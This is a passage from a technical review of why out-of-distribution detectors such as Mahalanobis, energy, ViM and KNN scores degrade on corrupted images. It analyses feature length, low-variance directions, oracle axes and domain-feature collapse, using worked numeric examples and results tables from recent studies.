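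They also report two exceptions:

- **Impulse noise on faces.** In a network that estimates age from a photo, Gaussian blur shortened the features, but impulse noise lengthened them and moved the predictions away from the constant. The predicted ages rose with the noise. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.
- **Adversarial digits.** When they altered MNIST digits to fool a classifier, the features became longer in every layer they measured. An attack of this kind may push features toward the directions to which the network responds most strongly.

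Impulse noise is one of the standard corruptions, unlike adversarial attacks. The face result comes from an age estimator, so it doesn't show that impulse noise lengthens features in an ImageNet classifier. But if the wrinkle explanation is right, any corruption that resembles a pattern a network has learned to detect could strengthen the network's response.

### Which layers suffer most?

In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how stable features are at different depths of a ResNet-18. They divided the change in each feature by the change in the image and called the feature robust if the ratio was below a chosen threshold. The share of robust features fell from early to late layers under Gaussian noise and fog, with similar results for 13 other corruptions. The comparison between layers depends partly on how the measure adjusts for activation size, because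 layers with larger activations tend to show larger changes.

They then tested whether the stability of early features matters for the rest of the network. They switched off either the more stable or the less stable half of the channels in the first stage and trained a new linear classifier on clean images. Corruption reduced accuracy less when they kept the more stable half, so some of the deep layers' problems under corruption start near the input.

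Length may also behave differently near the input. In a side experiment, Yang, Shi and colleagues used the length of the first layer's output to tell corrupted images from clean ones, treating longer outputs as a sign of corruption, whereas in later layers corruption shrinks the features. Longer outputs make sense for noise, which adds sharp local contrasts that early filters pick up, but blur removes such contrasts and might shorten the output.

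Lee and colleagues ran their detector, DART, on one layer at a time to see how well each layer separates known from new classes when both are corrupted. DART keeps one running average of the features of images it labels as known and another for those it labels as new. It scores each image by its relative distance to the two averages.

With CIFAR-100 as the known data and corrupted texture photos as the new data, noise reduced the separation between them more in the deeper layers, while motion blur and brightness changes reduced it more in the earlier layers. In a similar test with scene photos, Gaussian noise mainly affected the deep layers and defocus blur the early ones. Even for the best single block of layers, the AUROC had a standard deviation of 26 points across the 15 corruptions.

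Features can change a lot without becoming harder to separate, so the two studies' findings on motion blur don't necessarily conflict. Yang, Shi and colleagues found the least stable features in the deep layers, while Lee and colleagues found the greatest loss of separation in the early ones. For example, if known images average 0 along some direction and new ones average 4, blur that adds 10 to both changes every feature but leaves the gap at 4. Early layers mostly respond to edges and fine texture. If these were all that separated the two groups there, blur could remove the difference while changing the features less than it does in the deep layers.

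The DART results are also only indirect evidence about features. The detector works without labels and sometimes swaps its two averages, so it mistakes new images for known ones. Lee and colleagues added a correction for this, which abruptly improved results under glass blur, snow, fog and contrast changes. A poor result for one layer may therefore reflect a tracking error as well as a real loss of information.

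### Do the classes move closer together?

*Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) measured the spread of CLIP's image features under all 15 corruptions at five severities. The *between-class variance* is the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean, and the *within-class variance* is the average squared distance of images from their own class mean. Both shrank as severity increased. On CIFAR-100, over the 75 corrupted settings and the clean one, accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the between-class variance and 0.86 with the within-class variance.

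CLIP scales its image features to length one, so these figures measure only how widely the directions spread, not whether the unscaled vectors became shorter.

Bao and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model of two equally common classes. The features have four parts: a class signal with squared length M, background detail B that is unrelated to the class, a shift D that is the same for every corrupted image, and random noise N. After scaling to length one, the variances are

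between-class = M / (M + B + D + N) and within-class = (B + N) / (M + B + D + N).

(Their version multiplies D and N by the square of the severity, which is 1 here.) The table uses M = 4 and B = 4 as an example.

| Corruption adds | Between-class | Within-class | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Common shift only (D = 8) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Random noise only (N = 2) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
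| Both | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A common shift takes up part of the fixed length and leaves less for everything else, so both variances fall. Random noise alone would increase the within-class variance. Bao and colleagues found that both variances fell, so they infer that real corruptions add a substantial common shift.

In this model, the common shift doesn't change the ratio of between-class to within-class variance. It moves the classes closer together but shrinks the scatter within them by the same factor, so they overlap no more than before. Only the random noise increases the overlap. A fall in between-class variance therefore doesn't prove that the features have lost information about the classes, even though this variance tracks accuracy closely.

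*HOLE* (2025), a study of the clusters that features form, found that corruption splits classes into smaller clusters. It tested CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog or JPEG compression at three severities. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the number of clusters in layer 11 rose from 33 to 128, and a measure of how much each class stays in one cluster fell from 0.87 to 0.37. Each small cluster still consisted mostly of one class, so the classes had fragmented without mixing much.

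It isn't obvious how this fits with the shrinking spread in CLIP. The two studies examined different data, and the number of clusters depends on how close two points must be to count as connected. Clusters can also split while the overall spread falls, if the features bunch up in several places. Either way, a single mean would summarize a fragmented class less well than a compact one.

### How many directions change?

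Kirti and Zylberberg (2026), in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, studied a ResNet-18 that sorts microscope images of blood cells into eight types. For 11 types of corruption at five severities, they subtracted each image's clean features from its corrupted ones and looked for the main directions of change. The features have 512 dimensions, but 11 directions accounted for more than 90% of the variation in these differences.

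About 61% of the variation lay in the "signal subspace", the space spanned by the eight class means, even though eight directions are less than 2% of the 512 dimensions. The corruptions thus moved the features mostly along directions that the classifier uses to tell cells apart. Part of this could be a change in length, since a feature vector that shrinks moves back along its own direction, which is usually close to that of its class mean.

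Kirti and Zylberberg also trained networks with a penalty on signal-subspace variation that the class labels don't explain. The penalty changed the pattern considerably.

| | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Directions needed for 90% of the variation | 11 | 33 |
| Share of the variation in the signal subspace | 61.0% | 16.3% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Average accuracy on corrupted images | 57.9% | 61.0% |

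Corruption affected more directions in the networks with the penalty but did less harm, so the number of directions alone is a poor measure of damage. Kirti and Zylberberg estimated the ten main directions of change on separate images and removed them from the test features. This raised accuracy under corruption from 60.9% to 69.3% in the networks with the penalty. It lowered accuracy in the ordinary networks, which would be expected if those directions also carried information about the class.

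The same corruptions can therefore affect features very differently in two networks with the same architecture and training images and nearly the same clean accuracy. These are small networks trained on one kind of medical image, so the figure of 11 directions may not carry over to ImageNet.

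## Why do the two scores react differently to the same change in features?

The Mahalanobis score responds to a change in any feature direction, most strongly in directions that hardly varied among the training images. The energy score changes only if the logits change. A corruption can therefore raise the Mahalanobis score a hundredfold without changing the energy score. Shortening the feature vector can make an image look less familiar by energy but more familiar by Mahalanobis distance.

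The Mahalanobis ranking could fall below chance if the same corruption moves the features of known images further than those of new ones. This would happen if known classes produce stronger features and the corruption changes features in proportion to their strength. Several results fit this explanation, and some don't. Lee and colleagues, who measured the below-chance rankings, did not test it.

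### Directions that hardly varied in training

The covariance matrix of the training features has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the features are uncorrelated. For direction i, let λ_i be the training variance and a_i an image's deviation from the class mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then

Σ a_i² / λ_i,

where the sum runs over all directions. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, use this form to study what each direction contributes.

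Suppose an image sits at its class mean and a corruption shifts its features by 0.5 in one direction. If the training variance in that direction was 1, the shift adds 0.25 to the squared distance. If the variance was 0.0001, it adds 2,500. Each direction contributes exactly 1 on average over the training images, so the average squared distance for a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, is 2,048. A shift of 0.5 in the low-variance direction could therefore more than double a typical image's score.

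On clean images, this weighting often makes sense. If a feature was nearly constant over a million training images, an unusual value is a good sign of something new. Janiak and colleagues checked this by recomputing the score from only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance directions. For some networks, a few high-variance directions were enough for near-best detection of new classes, while for others it took most of the directions. For one vision transformer, the best result came mainly from the low-variance directions. Discarding those directions would therefore lose useful information on some networks.

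A feature that is nearly constant over clean photos may still change a lot in fog, but λ_i measures only how much features varied among training images.

A shift that affects every image equally can also do harm, even though it might seem to cancel out. Suppose all images shift by t standard deviations in one direction. An image that was u standard deviations from its class mean now contributes

(u + t)² = u² + 2ut + t².

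The term t² is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but 2ut varies with u. Two known images at u = 0.5 and u = −0.5 both contribute 0.25 before the shift. After a shift of t = 10, they contribute 110.25 and 90.25, so a small difference in u now separates them by 20 points. Many such differences can hide the real gap between known and new classes.

### Energy and the largest logit

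Let m be an image's largest logit and C the number of classes. The sum of the exponentials of the logits is at least exp(m), because it includes that term, and at most C · exp(m), because no term is larger. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign gives

−m − log C ≤ energy ≤ −m.

The energy is close to −m when the largest logit, m, is far above the others, and close to −m − log C when all the logits are nearly equal. With C = 1,000 classes, log C is about 6.9.

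Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. Corruption that moves the features in those directions has no effect on the energy score, but every one of those directions counts toward the Mahalanobis distance.

Changes that do reach the logits have a limited effect on the energy, which can never change by more than the logit that changed the most. If no logit moves by more than 0.5, neither does the energy. The Mahalanobis score, by contrast, divides by the variance, which can turn 0.5 into 2,500 when the variance is tiny.

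Energy has a different weakness because its range narrows as the logits shrink. Halving the logits (6, 1, 0) raises the energy from −6.01 to −3.12, and reducing them all to zero raises it to −log 3, or −1.10. With three classes, every image whose logits are all zero gets this energy, so the score can no longer separate images of known classes from images of new ones.

Shrinking alone doesn't necessarily lower AUROC, though. If every image's logits shrink by the same factor, the order of the images by largest logit stays the same, and the energy ranking changes little. The ranking gets worse if the logits of known images shrink more than those of new ones, or if corruption adds random differences that don't shrink with the logits.

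### An invented example

In this example with invented numbers, a network has two features, z₁ and z₂, and two known classes. The first class has its mean at (4, 0), with a training variance of 1 in z₁ and 0.04 in z₂. The second is far enough away to ignore when computing the Mahalanobis score. The logits are z₁ for the first class and 0 for the second.

Now let a corruption add a quarter of z₁ to z₂ in both a known and a new image.

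| | Known image | New image |
|---|---|---|
| Clean features | (4.2, 0.1) | (2, 0.3) |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance, clean | 0.29 | 6.25 |
| Corrupted features | (4.2, 1.15) | (2, 0.8) |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance, corrupted | 33.1 | 20.0 |
| Energy, clean or corrupted | −4.215 | −2.127 |

On clean features, both scores correctly rate the new image as more unusual. The corruption reverses the Mahalanobis ranking because the known image has the larger z₁ and so moves further in z₂, by 1.05 compared with 0.5. The training standard deviation of z₂ is only 0.2, so these are shifts of 5.25 and 2.5 standard deviations. The energy doesn't change, because z₂ doesn't affect the logits.

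If the corruption also halves z₁, the gap between the two energies falls from 2.09 to 0.90. The energy score still ranks the two images correctly, but other variation can reverse the order more easily. If that variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 both before and after corruption, as in the model used for the earlier tests, the AUROC falls from 93% to 74%. The Mahalanobis ranking stays reversed, with scores of 36.7 for the known image and 25.0 for the new one.

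Scaling the corrupted vectors to length one, without halving z₁, restores the correct order of the Mahalanobis scores. The known image moves to (0.964, 0.264) and the new one to (0.928, 0.371), while the class mean, computed from scaled training vectors, is close to (1, 0). The known image is now closer to the mean in both coordinates, so it gets the lower score whatever the new variances are.

This works because scaling keeps only the direction of a vector, which here depends on the ratio z₂/z₁. The corruption adds 0.25 to both ratios, taking them from 0.02 to 0.27 for the known image and from 0.15 to 0.40 for the new one, so their order stays the same. If the corruption instead added a tenth of z₁² to z₂, the ratios would be 0.44 for the known image and 0.35 for the new one. The known image would then be further from the mean even after scaling, because scaling can only undo a reversal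 caused by differences in length.

### How a ranking falls below chance

Corruption can reverse a ranking only by raising the scores of known images more than those of new ones. In the invented example, this happens because the shift grows with feature strength.

Shifting both images by the same amount can also reverse which one is farther from the class mean. Suppose that, in one direction, a known image sits at the mean and a new one sits 3 standard deviations above it, so they contribute 0 and 9 to their squared Mahalanobis distances. If a corruption moves both down by 4 standard deviations, they end up at −4 and −1 and contribute 16 and 1.

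ViM's results give some evidence that low-variance directions are involved. ViM adds a term to the energy score for features outside the main training directions. In Lee and colleagues' joint-corruption test, ViM fell far below 50% on both ImageNet networks, while energy alone did not. So the added term must have been larger for known images than for new ones, by enough to outweigh the energy score.

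ViM and the plain Mahalanobis score also behaved almost identically under corruption. The table gives the AUROCs for each OOD set, with all images corrupted.

| OOD set | RegNetY, ViM | RegNetY, Mahalanobis | ResNet-50, ViM | ResNet-50, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 54.0% | 50.3% | 38.9% | 38.8% |
| Places | 25.7% | 21.2% | 17.6% | 18.8% |
| SUN | 23.5% | 18.9% | 14.9% | 16.0% |
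| iNaturalist | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.6% | 9.6% |
| Textures | 29.3% | 26.4% | 25.1% | 27.7% |

On corrupted images, the two scores are within five points of each other in all ten comparisons, whereas on clean images they differed by up to 18 points. Under corruption, both seem to depend mainly on their shared strong response to features outside the main training directions. This similarity doesn't show whether known images moved further because their features were stronger or because a common shift happened to move them in the wrong direction.

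### Feature length as a confounder

Müller and Hein found that the length of a feature vector can strongly affect the Mahalanobis score, whether or not the image shows a known class. The score is based on the assumption that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. In about 1,000 dimensions, such features would have nearly constant length within a class. In SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 1,024 features, lengths instead varied widely both within and between classes, and longer vectors got more OOD-like scores than shorter ones.

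They then changed the lengths directly by multiplying the features of new-class images by a constant, leaving the known images, the class means and the covariance matrix unchanged. Doubling the length made the detector catch every new image at the 95% threshold. Halving it made the detector accept every one as a known class, and so did shrinking the features to zero, even though a vector of zeros carries no information about the image.

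A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let R be an image's squared Mahalanobis distance from its class mean, and let M be the squared distance from the origin to that mean. If the image's deviation is uncorrelated with the direction of the mean, multiplying its features by s changes the squared distance to about

(1 − s)² M + s² R.

In a network with 1,000 features, the training average of R is 1,000. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that M = 400 and a new image has R = 1,500. At its original length, the image scores 1,500 and looks unusual. At half the length, it scores 100 + 375 = 475, well below the average training image. At double the length, it scores 400 + 6,000 = 6,400. Shrinking the vector lowers the score because it moves the vector toward the origin, which is closer to a class mean than most training images are. The origin can be this close when training vectors differ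 a lot in length, because the variance toward and away from the origin is then large and distances in that direction add little to the score.

The energy score reacts to feature length in the opposite way. Ignoring the last layer's biases, halving the features halves the logits, which usually raises the energy and makes the image look more OOD. Energy therefore tends to flag an image with a short feature vector, while the Mahalanobis score may accept it.

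Müller and Hein tested Mahalanobis++, which scales all training and test vectors to the same length, on 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets, using only clean images. The table shows the average share of OOD images accepted at the 95% threshold across the five datasets, so lower is better.

| Model | Energy | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 35.5% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
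| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 40.1% | 33.6% | 24.3% |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg" training | 33.7% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.9% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 47.3% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| Average of 44 models | 53.0% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

Scaling helped on 41 of the 44 models. Two of the exceptions are vision transformers trained with "augreg", a mix of data augmentation and regularization. Their features already had nearly constant lengths, so scaling had little to correct. The third is an ordinary ResNet-50. At the other extreme, scaling took a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive objective from accepting nearly all new images to accepting fewer than half, so feature length can ruin the Mahalanobis score even when the images are not degraded.

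Scaling also improved the fit of the covariance matrix, so part of the gain may come from a better description of the known classes rather than from ignoring the length of the test image. On SwinV2-B, Müller and Hein's measure of how much the class variances differ from the shared estimate fell from 0.26 to 0.12. The known images that the detector wrongly rejected also came from more classes, 728 compared with 634. Rejecting a random 5% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would affect about 920 of the 1,000 classes.

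The closest Müller and Hein come to testing corruption is a set of 17 simple synthetic tests, which include noise and single-color images. A detector failed a test if it accepted more than 10% of the images. The plain Mahalanobis score failed 5 tests on a ConvNeXtV2 model, 10 on SwinV2 and 14 on a CLIP-based transformer, while Mahalanobis++ failed none. Such images often produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors, which get plain Mahalanobis scores in the range for familiar images.

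But ordinary photos of new classes often had longer feature vectors than ImageNet photos, so the invented example's assumption that new classes have weaker features doesn't hold for every network. These measurements also don't show how corruption changes the lengths in either group, because a noise pattern differs from a photo with noise added.

### Spectrum and local dimension

Janiak and colleagues also asked why the Mahalanobis score works on some networks and not on others, but they looked at how the known classes are arranged in feature space. They compared many transformer models on clean ImageNet and the same kind of OOD sets, and found that two measurements of the known data, taken together, tracked how well the score worked.

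The spectral slope is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the within-class variances λ_i, sorted from largest to smallest. A steep line means that the variances fall quickly, so the Mahalanobis formula weights directions very unequally. With 1,000 directions, the last direction gets about 150 times the weight of the first if the slope is −0.005, and about 22,000 times if it is −0.01.

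The other is local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how many directions the data fill near a typical point. Doubling the radius around a point captures four times as many neighbors if the data lie on a flat sheet, and eight times as many if they fill a solid. Janiak and colleagues estimated this dimensionality from the distances to each image's 50 nearest neighbors.

Across models, detection errors tended to rise with the product of the local dimension and the steepness of the spectrum. One interpretation is a trade-off: known classes can vary in many local directions or have a steep spectrum, but a network with both tends to detect new classes poorly.

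They also tested whether dividing each feature vector by its length raised to a power β could improve detection. Setting β = 0 leaves the features unchanged, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best β varied widely between networks and OOD sets, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. On 12 models, the average share of OOD images accepted was 37.2% for the plain score, 36.0% for Mahalanobis++ and 35.3% with β chosen for each model using only known images.

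These gains are much smaller than the 7.6 points that Müller and Hein report, so the benefit of removing length depends heavily on the choice of models. Across networks, lower values of the product are correlated with better detection, but within one network the rule for choosing β usually picks the β at which the product is highest. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the two patterns need not agree. The product seems more useful as an empirical guide than as an explanation.

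Both measurements come from clean images of known classes, so each network has one value of each. They can't explain why the same network ranks clean images correctly and corrupted ones backwards, or why one corruption does more damage than another. At most, a steep slope might identify networks on which a small shift in the wrong direction would be especially harmful. Testing that would require comparing the slope with the drop in detection performance under corruption across many networks.

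A different part of their analysis is more directly useful here. They write the squared Mahalanobis distance as a product of two factors:

- *size*, the ordinary squared distance from the class mean
- *stretch*, the average of the weights 1/λ_i, with each direction counted according to its share of the deviation

The table applies this split to the invented example.

| | Size | Stretch | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
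|---|---|---|---|
| Known image, clean | 0.05 | 5.8 | 0.29 |
| New image, clean | 4.09 | 1.5 | 6.25 |
| Known image, corrupted | 1.36 | 24.3 | 33.1 |
| New image, corrupted | 4.64 | 4.3 | 20.0 |

Even after corruption, the new image is further by ordinary distance from the class mean than the known image is. The ranking reverses because almost all of the known image's deviation now lies in z₂, where the weight is 25. In real features, the split would show whether a reversed ranking comes from known images moving far or moving in heavily weighted directions.

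### Does length explain the joint-corruption results?

The best evidence for the length account is that scaling the vectors removed the reversals. In Lee and colleagues' test with equally corrupted images, scaling raised the Mahalanobis AUROC from 26% to 62% on RegNetY and from 22% to 76% on the ResNet-50. On iNaturalist, where the unscaled score had done worst, the AUROC rose even more, from 14% to 72% on RegNetY and from 10% to 78% on the ResNet-50.

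Length probably isn't the whole explanation, because Mahalanobis++ still lost much of its ability to separate known images from new ones. In the bell-curve model, it kept about 23% of the gap it had on clean images with RegNetY and 48% with the ResNet-50. Whatever caused the rest of the loss changed the directions of the vectors.

The results for the nearest-neighbor score (KNN) are harder to explain by feature length. KNN also scales vectors to length one, yet its AUROC on corrupted images was only 38% with RegNetY and 59% with ResNet-50. The ranking on RegNetY can therefore fall below chance without differences in length, so the length explanation fits ResNet-50 better than RegNetY. Low-variance directions can't be the only cause, because KNN doesn't divide by training variances. On RegNetY, corrupted photos of known classes apparently pointed further away from the training features than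 corrupted photos of new classes did.

Shrinkage alone can't explain the results either. Kang and colleagues found that corruption usually shortens feature vectors. If corruption did nothing else, corrupted photos would tend to look more familiar than clean ones by the Mahalanobis score on networks like SwinV2-B. But in the BROAD benchmark, which used a ResNet-50, the corrupted photo looked more unusual by the last-layer score in 75% of pairs. Corruption must therefore also push features away from the class means, as it does in the invented example. Pure shrinkage might fit the brain recordings better, since strong high-pass filtering made them look more typical, but that study didn't measure feature lengths.

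To test the length account directly, researchers could record the length of each image's feature vector in the joint test before and after corruption, and check whether corrupted known images have longer vectors than corrupted new ones. If they don't, the length account is wrong in its simplest form. If they do, researchers could then rescale all the corrupted vectors to one common length while keeping the original class means and covariance matrix. Unlike Mahalanobis++, this would change only the test vectors, so any recovery couldn't come from a better covariance estimate.

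The standard corruptions are applied artificially to clean photos, so researchers can measure exactly how far each photo's features move in each direction. If strong features are the cause, the movement should grow with the length of the original vector, and known images should gain most of their extra distance in low-variance directions. If a common shift is the cause, known and new images should move by about the same amount, with new images moving toward the known classes and known images moving away from them. The test would be worth running on both RegNetY and the ResNet-50, because scaling helped them by very different amounts.

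## Is the difference between known and new classes lost, or is the reference out of date?

A score can fail on corrupted images for two reasons. Corruption may shift the features so that the score's fixed reference no longer matches them, while known and new classes remain separable. A new reference would then restore detection. Or corruption may make the two groups' features overlap so much that no score computed from them can separate the groups.

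An outdated reference explains most of the ImageNet results better than a lost difference between known and new classes does, though the most severe corruption may also destroy part of that difference. For corrupted ImageNet-O pictures and for a small transformer, partial loss is at least as plausible. A theory called domain-sensitivity collapse describes how training can weaken the features that detection needs, but it concerns a different kind of network and shift.

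### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a network has one feature. Known images average 0 and new ones average 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is the distance from 0. If a corruption lowers the feature by 6 in every image, the averages become −6 and −2. The known image then scores higher than the new one in almost every pair, but measuring the distance from −6 would restore the original ranking. If the corruption instead gives both groups the same average and the same spread, every score has an AUROC of 50%, whatever its reference.

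The difference between known and new classes can also be partly lost. If the gap shrinks from 4 to 0.5, the best possible AUROC is 64%, and an outdated reference can lower the actual result further.

A ranking far below chance therefore rules out a complete loss of the difference between known and new classes. With the ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis score gets 22% on equally corrupted images. Reversing its ranking would give 78%, well above energy's 61% on the same images, so judging by energy alone would have made the loss look much greater.

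### The oracle axis

Lee and colleagues looked for the remaining difference directly. They compared how strongly known and new images activate each unit of the network and found some units where the two groups differ sharply. They then averaged the features of all the known test images to get a point p_I, and those of all the new test images to get a point p_O. The line joining the two points is the oracle axis:

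d = p_I − p_O.

The axis gives the most weight to channels whose averages differ most. A channel with equal averages but different spreads gets no weight, even though a detector could use the difference in spread.

An image's score is b / (a + b), where a is its distance to p_I and b is its distance to p_O. An image with a = 3 and b = 5 gets 0.625. The score is 0.5 when the distances are equal and rises as the image gets closer to the known average.

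On ImageNet, the oracle's AUROC was high and nearly the same for clean and corrupted images. Lee and colleagues plot these results without listing the values, but the results for DART, their detector that estimates the axis without labels, are a rough guide. On RegNetY, DART's AUROC averaged 96.1% on clean images and 89.1% on corrupted ones, which they describe as close to the oracle's. The axis drifts as the corruption changes, so an axis measured on foggy images may not work on snowy ones.

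This is good evidence that the network as a whole still responds differently to known and new classes. It is weaker evidence about the last-layer features, because DART combines several layers and the plain Mahalanobis score uses only the last. If corruption had removed the difference from the last layer but not from earlier ones, DART could still work, but updating the Mahalanobis reference would not help.

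### The separation bound

Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for why the axis works. They take the features just after a batch-normalization layer and score each image by its position along d, with the average new image at zero. The average known image then scores ‖d‖², the squared length of d.

The argument needs a limit on how widely each group scatters along the axis. Let Σ_C be the covariance matrix of group C, either known or new. The assumption is that

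dᵀ Σ_C d ≤ κ‖d‖²

for both groups, so κ is an upper limit on the variance in the direction of d. With the threshold halfway between the averages, an image lands on the wrong side only if it strays at least ‖d‖²/2 from its group's average. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity can stray that far, then gives

error rate in each group ≤ 4κ / ‖d‖².

If the averages are 10 standard deviations apart, at most 4% of each group is on the wrong side. If they are two standard deviations apart, the limit is 100%, so it is uninformative.

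Lee and colleagues argue that ‖d‖ is large because the factor of about 23.3 in the ResNet-50's last batch-normalization layer enlarges the gaps, which add up over 2,048 channels.

But the layer multiplies the spread by the same factor. Suppose a channel has a gap of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. After multiplication by 23.3, the gap is 2.33 and the standard deviation is 1.165, so the averages are still two standard deviations apart. In the bound, κ and ‖d‖² both grow by a factor of 23.3², which cancels out. If the factors differed greatly across channels, they could change how well the axis separates the groups, but they vary by only about 6%. The factor of 23.3 is therefore not evidence that the groups are separable. It also can't explain why the axis works on CLIP's vision transformer, where DART reached 96.3% on corrupted images, because that network has no batch normalization.

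Adding up differences over many channels is a better argument, but only if the channels vary independently. Suppose the two averages are 0.2 standard deviations apart in each of 2,048 channels. If the channels are uncorrelated, the bound limits errors to about 5%. A correlation of just 0.05 between every pair of channels makes the variance along the axis about 103 times larger, which makes the bound useless. The AUROC is then about 74% if the features are normally distributed.

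So the argument depends on κ, and Lee and colleagues assume a limit on it without deriving one for corrupted images, where it may be harder to satisfy. The strength and pattern of a corruption can vary from image to image, and if heavier fog shifts many channels together, it adds correlated variation. Researchers would have to measure whether that variation lies along the axis.

The bound can also understate how well the features separate the groups. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, the line between two averages is not always the best direction for separating groups. For example, two features might each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, with the group averages differing by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. Along the line between the averages, the AUROC is 76%. Subtracting one feature from the other cancels most of their shared variation and separates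 the groups almost perfectly. A poor result on the oracle axis therefore wouldn't prove that the information is gone.

### Labels and mixed sources

Computing the axis from the same labeled images it scores can make the groups look separated when they don't differ. If 2,048 features were independent random noise with no difference between the groups, the two averages would still differ by chance, and the images used to compute them would tend to fall closer to their own group's average. The projection onto the axis would have an AUROC of almost 100% with 100 images per group, 84% with 2,000, and 67% with 10,000.

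The effect is probably smaller in the actual test. Lee and colleagues define the averages over all the test images, and correlations between real features leave fewer independent directions for chance differences. Overfitting alone is therefore unlikely to explain a consistently high AUROC, but it could hide a modest loss under corruption.

A more serious limitation is that the labels reveal where the new classes lie. The axis shows that a network separates ImageNet from, say, texture photos in fog, but someone who knows only what ImageNet classes look like in fog might not be able to detect the textures, because the best feature directions differ between OOD sets. Li and colleagues found this difference on clean images.

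A single axis also works less well when the new images are varied. DART's AUROC was between 91% and 95% when Lee and colleagues mixed two OOD sets, but it fell to 68.08% when they mixed all five. This drop may be unrelated to corruption, because the comparison scores for the two-set mixtures closely match those for RegNetY on clean images.

One explanation is that the average of very different new images represents none of them well. If known images lie near 0, half the new images near 3 and the other half near −3, the known and new images have the same average, so the axis between the averages has no length. The distance from 0 would still separate the two groups well. But the 68.08% result comes from an estimated axis, which can also be wrong because DART has to guess the labels. Lee and colleagues report no oracle result for this mixture.

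### Domain-sensitivity collapse

The argument for lost information is that training removes information a classifier doesn't need to predict the class. If every training image is a tissue slide, knowing that an image is a tissue slide doesn't help to identify the type of tissue. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue that training therefore removes this information completely. They model training as compression that keeps as little information about the image as possible while still predicting its class. They prove that if this compression is ideal, the features contain no information about the domain, meaning the general kind of image.

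They accept that real networks may not compress fully, and use Fano's inequality to cover partial loss. For an equal mix of two groups, a detector with a 5% error rate must have at least 0.71 of the 1 bit needed to identify the group. They also read poor detection as a sign of low information, which doesn't follow. A 50% error rate only implies at least 0 bits, which is always true. The features might contain the full bit even if the detector fails to use it, for example because its reference is out of date.

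The group's later paper makes a more cautious claim. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, use "domain-sensitivity collapse" for a network that squeezes almost all variation into the few directions that separate its classes. These directions form the class subspace. Let τ² be an upper limit on the average squared length of the part of a known image's features outside it, and let ε be the difference between known and new images inside it. For the Euclidean nearest-neighbor distance, the theorem is

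W₁ ≤ Lε + 4Lτ²,

where L is at most 1 and W₁ is how far, on average, one would have to move the known images' scores to match the distribution of the new images' scores. If ε and τ are both small, the two sets of scores are close together.

But scores can be close together and still distinguish known classes from new ones. If all known images score about 0.01 and all new ones about 0.03, W₁ is only 0.02, but the AUROC is 100%. The proof also seems to support a weaker bound than the theorem gives. When τ = 0.1, 4τ² is only 0.04, but a new image could match a training image inside the class subspace and still be 0.1 away from it outside that subspace.

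The theorem doesn't cover the Mahalanobis score. Yang, Kar and colleagues argue that this score also fails, because practical versions add a constant to the variances, which limits the weight of low-variance directions. But if the constant is tiny, even a small difference outside the class subspace can dominate the score.

The result for energy is more convincing. Let W be the matrix that turns features into logits, and let η be the most it can amplify anything outside the class subspace. Then, for energy,

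W₁ ≤ ‖W‖ε + ητ,

where ‖W‖ is the most that W can amplify any feature vector. For MSP, the last term is at most twice as large. When η is close to zero, energy barely responds to anything outside the class subspace, even if the features there still show that an image is unusual.

The main experiment used eight single-domain datasets, including tissue slides, satellite images, food photos and rocks. Yang, Kar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on about two thirds of the classes in each. They tested it on the remaining classes and on images from other domains, such as handwritten digits, scenes and chest X-rays. The table gives the average AUROC.

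| Score | Images from other domains | New classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.0% | 73.0% |
| Energy | 81.7% | 72.9% |
| KNN | 87.4% | 72.2% |
| ViM | 90.8% | 73.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.2% | 72.4% |
| Mahalanobis on untouched DINOv2 features | 99.6% | 62.3% |

DINOv2 learned from a wide range of unlabeled images. Its near-perfect result on other domains shows that the images contain a clear difference that scores from the trained ResNet-50 only partly detect. But the Mahalanobis score still reached 91.2% on the ResNet-50, so the difference is weaker there but still present. In 38 of 40 dataset splits, images from other domains also had longer components outside the class subspace than known images. Yang, Kar and colleagues therefore don't claim that no score could recover the signal.

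To restore it, they retrained the ResNet-50 to predict both the class and the part of DINOv2's features that doesn't separate the classes. On other domains, this raised the Mahalanobis AUROC to 95.6% and energy's to 85.4%. This supports the view that ordinary training discards useful information, but the new network may also have learned information from DINOv2 that the old one hadn't learned.

The severity of feature collapse doesn't predict detection performance well. Yang, Kar and colleagues measure collapse by the effective number of directions in which features vary. They call the collapse severe for both clothing and food, where this number was close to the number of classes. Yet when the Mahalanobis detector caught 95% of images from other domains, it wrongly flagged 6% of the clothing images and 52% of the food images.

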